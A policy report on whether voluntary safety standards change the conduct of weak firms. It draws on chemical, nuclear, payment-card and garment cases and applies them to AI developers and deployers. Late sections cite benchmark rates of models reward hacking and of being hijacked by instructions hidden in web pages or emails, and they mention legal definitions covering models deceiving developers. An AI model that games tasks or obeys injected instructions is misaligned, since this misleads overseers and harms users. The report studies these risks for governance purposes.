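| Levine and Toffel | ISO 9001, injuries | Nearly 1,000 Californian companies | Matching | Slightly lower injury rates, no fall in injury costs |
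| Lo and colleagues | OHSAS 18001, workplace safety | 211 listed US manufacturers | Event study | Better safety |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | OHSAS 18001, injuries | US workplaces | Certification records joined to official injury data | 20% in adopters' favour, according to BSI |

Overall, the results are better for the ISO standards and OHSAS 18001 than for Responsible Care. Outside audits may not explain the difference. ISO certification requires one and Responsible Care at first did not, but when Responsible Care added them, neither emissions nor accidents changed measurably. The type of firm that joins may matter more. Responsible Care attracted firms that were dirtier than their peers and wanted to repair their reputations, which joining could help them do without much change in conduct.

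Researchers also disagree about voluntary environmental programmes more generally. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe one group who find these programmes quite effective at reducing pollution and another who argue "with equal conviction" that they are useless or even counterproductive.

### Whether the worst firms joined and improved

An average safety gain among firms that adopt a standard would not show that the standard works as a floor, because the gain could come entirely from firms that were already fairly safe. If five adopters have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 injuries a year, the average is 10. A standard that halves injuries at the four safer firms and does nothing at the fifth lowers the average to 8. So does a standard that cuts the fifth firm's injuries from 30 to 20 and leaves the others unchanged. Advocates of a floor need the second result, because it improves the least safe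 firm.

As advocates predicted, firms that polluted more than their peers did join Responsible Care. King and Lenox also found that dirtier firms improved faster in the following year, whether or not they were members, though this may partly reflect recovery from a bad year. Membership itself brought no visible improvement.

In a working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether the programme affected dirty and clean plants differently. They found that dirtier plants fared somewhat better than cleaner ones, as the floor argument predicts, and suggest that these plants may have felt more pressure from other members or learned more from them. But the effect was tiny. Counting each plant once for every year in the data, they found that membership significantly reduced pollution per employee in only 77 cases among members, or about 1%, and significantly raised it in 2,459, roughly a third.

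The accident study is the best evidence for the advocates, because Responsible Care members' plants began with a high accident rate and seem to have lowered it. The main estimate is that members would have had 4.3 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the actual rate at non-members, which would mean that dangerous plants became much safer. However, the model assumes the programme had the same effect on every plant's underlying risk, so it automatically produces larger reductions where the risk is higher. The study therefore shows that members probably improved as a group, but not that their worst plants did.

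Evidence from the other standards is thinner on this point. The ISO 14001 result is an average, and controlling for facilities' past emissions makes the comparison fairer but does not show which facilities improved. In Levine and Toffel's sample, only about 0.6% of companies adopted ISO 9001 in a given year, so the adopters were a small and perhaps unusual group. Matching estimates the standard's effect on firms like those, not on firms that would have to be pushed into adopting it. The same limit applies to the results for the 211 manufacturers with OHSAS 18001. A certificate can help buyers find suppliers that are already safe without making any firm safer, but a standard meant to set a minimum has to change the firms that would otherwise fall below it.

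Many weak firms never joined. In the working paper's data on Responsible Care, members' plants had an average of 264 employees, while non-members' plants had 102. Half of the plants outside the programme belonged to firms with a single plant, compared with 3% of those inside. So the weak firms that joined were mostly large companies with a public reputation to protect. Among AI firms, they resemble a well-known developer with poor safety practice more than a small supplier of recruitment software.

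Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also estimated what would have happened if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined and responded as the members did. Pollution per employee would have risen significantly at 377 of them and fallen significantly at 17. By this estimate, persuading more firms to join would have increased pollution under the rules of the time. King and Lenox blame those rules. They contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's safety body, which could rely on a government regulator to punish firms that ignored it.

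## What has made weak firms comply with a standard

Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, four other schemes give someone the power to penalize a careless firm for falling short. A trade body, a group of card companies and two governments wrote the rules, so none of the four enforces a consensus standard in the strict sense. But a consensus standard could be enforced in the same way.

A firm that cares only about money will comply if

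C < p × L,

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone catches a firm that does not comply, and L is what the firm then loses. Suppose compliance costs $50,000 a year and a firm that is caught loses a contract worth $400,000. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected loss is $40,000 and the firm will take the risk. At 20% the expected loss is $80,000 and it will comply. In a voluntary scheme L has a ceiling, because a member can always leave. If membership is worth $30,000 a year to this firm, no threat from the association will make it spend $50,000. The enforcer has to control something the firm cannot easily do without.

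### Nuclear plants and their peers' grades

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for stricter regulation and also told the industry to police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the industry's transformation as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that an accident at one company's plant could ruin the others.

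The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff of other utilities who joined for a single inspection. The team spent two weeks at each site, assessed how staff performed in simulator exercises, and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers to think of safety as ticking boxes.

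Each year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Executives who thought a colleague was taking too much risk sometimes offered to lend staff.

Poor grades also meant higher insurance premiums. Utilities insure their plants against on-site damage through an industry mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged well-rated sites less. It expected customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried the alternative, and the National Commission thought the insurer would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO.

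Over three decades, automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the industry's collective radiation accident rate fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused, because every utility belonged to it and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close plants, was inspecting the same ones. The National Commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped".

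Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, is more useful for separating the effects of the two enforcers. INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed the events in a letter that the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988). INPO's inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later they put the plant in the lowest category, 5, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". In October 1986 they found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on shift. Six General Electric engineers, hired by the company to make the operators more professional, had reported them after failing to get management to act. That September INPO gave the plant another 5.

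This history does not quite fit the National Commission's description, in which a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown and INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. The plant ran for more than a year after its first 5, and in his letter Pate attributes the order to the reports of sleeping operators. INPO's warnings may have made the NRC more ready to act, but they did not make the company fix its plant. The insurer did not make the company fix it either, although the company had agreed in 1984 that the insurer should receive INPO's reports.

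The company changed after much heavier penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the cost of the shutdown at about $250 million, including replacement power and a share of what was then the largest fine in NRC history. In his letter to a committee of the company's board, Pate blamed senior management and asked that copies go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to the advocacy group Three Mile Island Alert, Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after the criticism became public. NRC (1988) records that by April the company had a new chief executive, who accepted that the shutdown had been necessary.

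INPO had found the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but it needed a regulator that could stop the plant from earning money. Its judgement later helped to remove the people responsible. Some critics doubt that INPO is strict enough even with that support. Greenpeace, which opposes nuclear power, complains that INPO lacks public transparency and failed to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

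### Contracts behind payment cards

Shops that take payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for protecting card details. Five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, set up the council that maintains it. The networks enforce the standard by contract, holding each shop's bank responsible for the shop's compliance, and the bank passes the obligation on to the shop in its own contract. A shop that doesn't comply may have to pay penalties to its bank, and one that leaks card numbers may also have to pay for fraud and replacement cards. Ultimately, it can lose the ability to take cards. A shop can't escape the obligation by changing banks, because the new bank will have made the same promise to the networks.

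Even so, many companies comply only for a while. Verizon has published the share of organisations that still met every PCI requirement when assessors checked them between annual validations. It rose from about 11% in 2012 to 55% in 2016, fell to 28% in 2019 and recovered to 43% in 2020. Verizon sells security services, including PCI assessments, so it gains from the impression that firms need more help. Its sample also leaves out most small shops, because it includes only organisations that assessors visited. The figures are better evidence that firms fall out of compliance after passing an audit than of how many merchants comply overall.

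Verizon has also reported that none of the breached companies its investigators examined was fully compliant at the time of the breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because investigators already know that something failed and look much harder for faults than an assessor does in an ordinary year. A fair test would compare breaches at otherwise similar firms with and without the controls, which is difficult when nearly every firm that takes cards has to follow the same rules.

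The smallest shops usually assess themselves by questionnaire, so violations are unlikely to be caught before a breach. Many hand card payments to a specialist company, which leaves them with far fewer requirements to meet. The scheme's most useful effect on weak firms may be that it gave them a reason to stop storing card numbers, so they did not have to become good at computer security.

### Five controls for British suppliers

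The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to get organisations to adopt five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, access controls, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire and an outside body checks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. Since October 2014 the government has required a certificate from suppliers bidding for certain central government contracts, such as those that involve handling personal information.

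A supplier without the certificate loses only the contract, and a firm that never sells to the government can ignore the scheme unless another customer asks for it, so the rule strongly affects only a limited group of firms. The basic certificate costs a few hundred pounds, so a small supplier can afford it much more easily than a management-system certificate.

As evidence that the scheme works, the government says that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. This could easily be a selection effect, since certified firms may also differ from others in size and in the kind of data they hold. Small British firms can also receive cyber insurance with their certificate, so some certified firms may have a policy they didn't choose and rarely think of claiming on.

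Direct tests of the controls are better evidence because they do not depend on which firms choose to certify. Researchers at Lancaster University examined attacks on small firms' networks that use widely available tools against known weaknesses, and found that the five controls would stop or limit most of them. This finding assumes that firms keep the controls running, and the PCI figures suggest that many would not. The controls would also do little against a skilled attacker with a new technique.

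### Garment factories and their buyers

The only randomised evidence on these schemes comes from garment factories in Bangladesh. Bangladeshi law required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but many did not comply properly. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 multinational clothing companies that had agreed to enforce the law on their suppliers through the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a coalition of US buyers. A supplier that defied the coalition risked losing business with several large customers at once.

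Boudreau's 2020 abstract describes a trial of 84 factories in which the coalition enforced the rule at 41, chosen at random. Random choice removes the selection effect, because careful factories were as likely to end up in one group as in the other. Factories could still have hidden breaches, but Boudreau notes in the supplement that this would distort the estimated effect only if enforcement changed how truthfully they reported. That is a real possibility, since a factory under pressure has more reason to hide breaches.

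Enforcement made factories comply better with the law and improved safety. Boudreau, in *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, calls the gain in safety indicators small but statistically significant. Wages, employment and labour productivity did not fall.

However, Boudreau found that the improvement came from the better-managed factories. Those with worse management practices did not improve, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. If the badly managed factories were also the least safe, the scheme did not raise standards where this was most needed. Management quality is not the same as safety, so the most dangerous factories may still have improved. But the finding shows that pressure from an important customer may not be enough if a firm's managers cannot organise a response.

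The formula at the start of this section leaves this out. It assumes that any firm can buy compliance at some price C, but a badly run factory may have to replace its managers to comply. Peach Bottom was similar. The company produced one improvement plan after another from 1985, and Pate thought the same managers in new positions would not change much.

### What the power to expel changes

A trade association can usually threaten only to expel a member, and whether it carries out that threat may affect who joins. Lenox reports that he and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirtier firms had a history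 of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsions explain the difference. They had just four programmes to compare, and these differed in other ways too. The textile programme, for example, was optional for the association's members, and those who joined tended to supply clothing brands that cared about environmental conduct.

Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes one association that did expel firms, the National Association of Chemical Distributors. The association adopted a code in 1991 and suspended several companies the next year for not submitting their self-assessments. All of them then complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing an outside check of their policies. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits, and it expelled nine more companies that would not accept them. The chemical manufacturers'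 association, which ran Responsible Care, maintained that it had never expelled anyone, though some members reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

The distributors were stricter because their suppliers checked on them. Under Responsible Care, chemical manufacturers were supposed to check how distributors handled their products. Distributors grew tired of a different audit from every supplier, and one recognised audit was cheaper. Nash calls this lead industry regulation, meaning that large firms with reputations to protect set rules for the smaller firms they trade with. Dropping a distributor is also simpler than disciplining a fellow member. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized chemical companies in which all had begun to demand more of their distributors, and a handful had dropped some that fell short.

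It is much less clear that the distributors became safer. The compulsory audit checked that a company had a procedure for unloading dangerous chemicals, not how its workers unloaded a truck. A group of manufacturers thought this too weak and paid for a separate inspection of what happened on site. Nash wrote that nobody had yet studied the code's effect on environmental results.

Expulsion also does little by itself to raise the minimum standard across an industry. It makes membership a better sign of quality, because careless firms leave or never apply, but those firms go on operating. If a scheme has ten members with 2 accidents each and two with 20, expelling the two lowers the members' average from 5 accidents to 2, but the industry still has 60 accidents. The industry gains only if customers then avoid the two firms, or if the fear of losing customers makes them improve. Manufacturers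 backed the distributors' code and could refuse to deal with an expelled firm. An association without such backing can maintain standards among its members but has little influence over other firms.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, lists what makes self-regulation work: first a direct penalty, then an impartial check on compliance and a way to revise the rules. He notes that industry associations may break antitrust law by punishing rivals, so effective programmes rely on the threat of government regulation or the power of outside organisations. The four schemes suggest further conditions, which AI meets to different degrees.

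The most obvious reason weak firms have complied is that they faced a common enforcer. They could not avoid the rule by switching banks or insurers, and could not easily avoid it by finding other foreign customers. AI has no such enforcer yet, and the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start with the leading developers. The few firms that rent out computing power and host models may be best placed to enforce a standard as the card networks do, since most small developers and deployers need one of them. They could write minimum safety practices into their contracts, but they would be policing their own paying customers, and a firm could avoid the contracts by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

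Governments can also be common enforcers. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, who sponsored the bill, proposes New York's data-security law as the model for AI. The state requires businesses that hold consumers' data to take reasonable precautions, and its Attorney General can sue those that don't. Bores writes that "This works" and cites settlements and lawsuits, which show that the state catches some careless companies, but he gives no figures on whether breaches fell. His bill, as the legislature passed it, covered companies that spent more than $100 million on training the most capable models, so it would have exempted most weaker firms.

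Failures also have to be visible to the enforcer. When a shop leaks card numbers, banks can often trace the fraud by looking for a shop that all the victims used. An inspector can see an operator asleep or find that a factory has no safety committee. AI failures are harder to trace. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that a model was biased, and the developer of an open-weight model has no record of someone running it to plan an attack. INPO sent experienced people to look inside plants and kept the results private so that staff would speak freely. That could work for AI developers, but Peach Bottom's managers played down the problems even to their own industry's inspectors, and INPO had to fight to see the company's internal investigation.

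Mutual dependence is probably strongest among the leading developers. Before Three Mile Island, US utilities behaved like "independent baronies", in Rees's account, and the accident persuaded them that one careless company could destroy them all. An AI disaster could bring strict regulation on every leading developer. But the utilities mostly had their own territories and could lend each other engineers without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. The National Commission expected the same difficulty in the oil industry, where companies were more varied than the utilities and feared that inspections would reveal their secrets. Dependence among deployers is weak, since a hospital does not lose patients because a recruitment firm used a biased model.

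The enforcer also needs requirements worth enforcing. Cyber Essentials asks for five controls that have been shown to stop common attacks, and US nuclear plants used only a few designs, so a lesson from one often applied to another. Some AI practices are equally well established. Protecting model weights takes the same software updates and access controls that any company needs, and a deployer can log incidents and keep an untested model away from customers' records. An enforcer could demand these practices now, but it could not yet demand a proven way of monitoring the most capable agents, because the leading developers do not have one.

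Finally, the weak firm has to be able to comply. Many firms that deploy AI are small and have no specialist staff, so pressure alone may produce what Boudreau saw in the badly managed factories. INPO's members lent staff to struggling plants, and small shops handed their card payments to specialists. A small firm using AI could similarly buy a hosted model from a provider that controls access, logs misuse and fixes faults, instead of running its own copy. The firm's safety would then depend largely on the provider's.

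## Whether AI standards reach followers, smaller labs and deployers

AI does not yet have an equivalent of the card networks, which can cut off a careless shop, so most AI firms have decided for themselves whether to adopt a common text on safety. Most of the texts they have adopted are summit pledges, EU codes of practice or policies that each firm wrote for itself, and few are consensus standards. They still provide useful evidence about which firms adopt voluntary documents and whether those firms look any more careful afterwards. The evidence is reasonable for nine well-known developers and much thinner for small laboratories and deployers.

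### How nine developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, extreme risks, governance and information sharing. Staff gathered public documents, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, and five companies returned a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas.

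| Developer | Overall score and grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Seoul commitments (2024) | Published a framework | EU code for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66, C+ | B- | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28, C | C+ | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01, C | C | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32, D+ | C- | Signed | Yes | Declined |
| Z.ai | 0.88, D- | D- | Signed | No | No public position |
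| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87, D- | D- | Not signed | No | No public position |
| xAI | 0.65, F | D | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47, F | F | Not signed | No | No public position |
| Mistral | 0.33, F | F | Signed | No | Signed |

The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models, so the low grades went to firms with fairly capable systems. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the results of its dangerous-capability tests to its decisions about release. This supports the advocates, whose case depends on some careless firms being capable enough to matter. The grades also give the critics some support, because even the three leaders scored a C or C+ and none of the nine scored above a D+ on extreme risks.

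The grades are less precise than they look. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02, though the index's text calls its grade a C+. If one of the seven reviewers had marked OpenAI a full letter higher in one of the six areas, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, enough for a C+. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The wide gap between Anthropic and xAI is very unlikely to be an accident of marking, but the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful.

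A company can also raise its score by publishing more. The institute had to assume that official documents were truthful, and it left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and another records whether it endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more able than people). Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the questionnaire. In an AFP report carried by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral replied that the index did not suit its open-weight approach to developing models. Releasing open weights may excuse Mistral from monitoring how people use its models, but it does not explain why the company has no published policy on what it tests before release.

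The order changes in the one area that covers observed outcomes, such as benchmark results and publicly reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta with a D- and xAI with an F. The reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to produce sexual images of minors. The Chinese companies' poor overall grades are therefore due in good part to what they have not published, and it is hard to say how much worse their practice is. Because the cut-off was in June, no grade reflects the Hugging Face attack or the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July.

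A newer source, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, summarises a TechCrunch article on 17 benchmarks of the models themselves, which the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but xAI's Grok 4.7 also did it 50.9% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

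Google DeepMind came third in the safety index, and another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, was the hardest to manipulate in a separate Gray Swan test. So one company's models can differ as much as models from two different companies. A standard that certifies how a company is run would miss this difference, though one that required each model to pass a test might detect it.

### What signing changed

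At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. Seven of the nine companies in the index made the promise. By June 2026, five of those seven had published a framework, and neither of the other two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had. On these figures, the pledge looks like a success.

Most of the pledge's apparent effect is a selection effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, so the pledge could have changed the outcome for only four signatories. Of these, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai have not. Meta and xAI may have acted for other reasons, since the Future of Life Institute links the recent round of new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. With so few firms, the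 effect of the pledge can't be separated from the effect of the law.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all made their published frameworks less strict by weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. In some cases, a pause now depends on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place. A formal consensus standard has the advantage that no company can rewrite it alone, the way it can rewrite its own framework, although a company could still stop following it.

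The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to law. The AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and providers can use the code to show that they meet them. They can do so until European standards for these duties exist, which will be August 2027 at the earliest. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's list has 21 names, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. It is unclear why the counts differ.

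Signing the code is weak evidence of a company's safety practice. Mistral signed all of it and came last in the index. Meta refused to sign, calling the code too restrictive, yet rose from sixth place to fourth. Meta must still comply with the Act, so its refusal mainly means that it has to prove compliance another way. The code may yet change Mistral's conduct, since the company has now told a regulator how it intends to comply, and the index covers less than a year after the first signatures.

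### What Chinese developers have published and signed

Chinese developers have signed few of the international texts. TechInformed found none among the EU code's early signatories, and the Commission's list of September 2026 contains none either. Of the three Chinese developers in the index, only Z.ai made the Seoul commitments, and it has not published the framework it promised.

But common rules do reach these companies, mostly through the Chinese government. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on basic security requirements for such services, which covers training data, the model and safety assessments. Alibaba helped draft a binding standard on labelling AI-generated content.

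These rules set a minimum of sorts, and Chinese developers have played a larger part in writing them than OpenAI has in writing ISO's standards. But the rules mainly address illegal content. DeepSeek's standard does not mention the risks of the most advanced models, and the 2023 rules do not require a provider to report that a model can build a cyberweapon. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed most of the Chinese companies' scores to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative, and one described leaving extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity".

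Z.ai's record is more mixed than that. It returned the questionnaire, its chief executive signed the statement on superintelligence, and it delayed GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing. A firm can evidently take a precaution that no document requires. But without such a requirement, outsiders could not have predicted the delay and cannot tell whether Z.ai will do the same for its next model.

Chinese companies are also beginning to discuss the larger risks in public. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the model developer MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds that developers set in advance and the ability to shut a system down, which are the main elements of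 a frontier safety framework. But the contributors do not speak for their employers, and the list includes no one from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Moonshot, which developed the Chinese open-weight models that Western institutes have tested most.

### Labs below the legal thresholds

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That much computing would take almost four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Developers above this threshold must publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Those with less revenue have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

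The definition of a serious incident is narrow too. It includes the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that occurs, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If an agent broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, the break-in might not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

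New York's RAISE Act began with a threshold based on training costs, but the final text uses terms from California's SB 53. It requires "frontier developers" to report critical safety incidents, which it defines as California does. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, or 24 hours in either state if lives are in immediate danger. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. According to the report, California still has to settle which companies these laws should cover as it puts SB 53 into practice.

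A computing threshold is likely to miss some fast followers. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year, and a leader trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The law covers that leader, but a year later a follower can build an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations and fall outside it. The revenue threshold could exempt a follower that gives its weights away and earns little from them. Regulators reasonably chose such thresholds to avoid burdening small firms, but a small firm with a capable model is one of the cases that advocates of a floor worry about most.

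*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) for outside checks on advanced developers, defines the frontier by performance instead, counting any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Given the estimated delay of four to seven months, that would include the strongest open-weight models from Z.ai, Moonshot and probably others. The proposal recommends a basic audit for all such developers and a stricter one for those closest to the leaders. Such a definition tracks danger more closely than a computing threshold does, but someone has to measure a system's performance before its developer knows whether the rule applies.

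The EU's rules cover somewhat smaller models than California's. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and providers of smaller general-purpose models still have duties on documentation and copyright. This may explain why the code's signatories include small developers such as the French company Pleias alongside Google and Microsoft. But the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so a small developer can sign and follow the whole code without ever having to test a model for dangerous abilities.

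Only general laws apply to a small laboratory below these thresholds, so a voluntary text such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework may be its only common reference for handling a model. That is a good reason to have one. It is much harder to establish whether small laboratories use these texts, because the safety index covers only nine companies. It omits even Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was capable enough for the British and American governments to test.

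### Deployers

ISO/IEC 42001 was the only international AI standard with much uptake when Roberts and Ziosi did their interviews, so a count of its certificates would help show how far AI standards reach, but it would need careful interpretation. A management-system certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope, so a bank with forty AI tools could certify its management of only one. A deployer may also advertise its supplier's certificate, which covers how the supplier runs its business, not how the deployer uses the product.

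The best figures on deployers come from the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. It has 190 signatories (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*), and the European Commission describes about half of them as small or recently founded companies. The code has one section for providers of AI systems and another for deployers. Signatories to the deployers' section include the airline Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola and the jeweller Bulgari. Meta signed this code, though it rejected the one for general-purpose models.

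The labelling code reached small firms and deployers for reasons that will not hold for every standard. The AI Act's labelling duties took effect on 2 August 2026, so signing helped firms meet an obligation they already had. Labelling is also fairly cheap, and outsiders can see whether a firm does it. Weak firms have complied elsewhere under similar conditions. Most countries have set no such deadline for keeping incident records or choosing a safe model, and a customer would rarely notice if a firm ignored a standard on either. Even 190 signatories are a tiny share of the organisations that use AI in Europe, and those that signed early are probably more careful than average.

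Insurers and public buyers could provide the missing pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in public procurement and insist that developers of advanced AI have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Their recommendation suggests that such demands were probably not routine in January 2026, at least for the most advanced developers. They also urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies. If an insurer excludes AI altogether, a weak firm has reason to worry but isn't told what to improve, as it would be if the insurer tied its premiums to a standard.

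Public buyers in Britain have shown with Cyber Essentials that they can ask small suppliers for a modest certificate. The equivalent for AI deployers might be a short list of controls rather than a full management system. The list could cover the choice of model, which can matter more than anything a small firm does afterwards. Gray Swan tested how often an attacker could hijack a model by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A firm that runs Nemotron on its own machines would need to add strong protections, because an incident log would not fix this weakness. According to iAfrica's summary, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, made a similar point about third parties that host an open-weight model themselves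 and need to know how safe it is by default.

### From adopting a document to changing conduct

Signatures and certificates measure adoption, which can rise while conduct stays the same, as happened in the chemical industry under Responsible Care. There are signs of the same gap in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have published whistleblowing policies, and Meta and Google DeepMind have disclosed parts of theirs, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta inconsistent with their policies. They thought Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a former employee to criticise it. In the institute's survey, OpenAI reported having no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident, although California law already obliged it to report the most serious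 ones.

Researchers who want to measure conduct need to see more than companies publish. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that companies that grant more access can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the insides of models, and to interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second relies less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often, so researchers studying conduct would have to reassess the same firms repeatedly.

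The safety index has covered some companies in several editions, but it cannot show how a standard affected them. Meta's rise in the index coincided with a fuller framework, which may have made the company more careful or may only have given the reviewers more to mark. There are too few developers of this size for any comparison to show which is true.

There are, however, thousands of deployers, enough for a trial. Researchers could recruit small firms that use AI and offer a randomly chosen half free help to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and obtain a certificate. Random choice would remove the selection effect, as it did in the study of garment factories in Bangladesh. The trial should measure what the firms do rather than what they write down. An investigator could plant a fault, for example by sending a recruitment tool two applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and see whether the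 firm notices the unequal result and corrects it within a month.

Suppose that 30% of firms without the offer would notice the fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to a share p, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [0.3 × 0.7 + p(1 − p)] ÷ (p − 0.3)²

firms. If the offer raises the share to 40%, that is about 350 firms in each group. This assumes a strong response. If the offer persuades an extra 40% of firms to adopt the standard, then adoption itself must raise the share by 25 percentage points to move the group average by 10. If the offer persuades only an extra 20%, the average moves by 5 points and each group needs nearly 1,400 firms. Testing the effect on the least careful quarter separately, as the floor argument requires, would multiply the numbers by roughly four again. The trial would be expensive, though certification bodies and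 governments that promote the standard have an obvious interest in paying for part of it.

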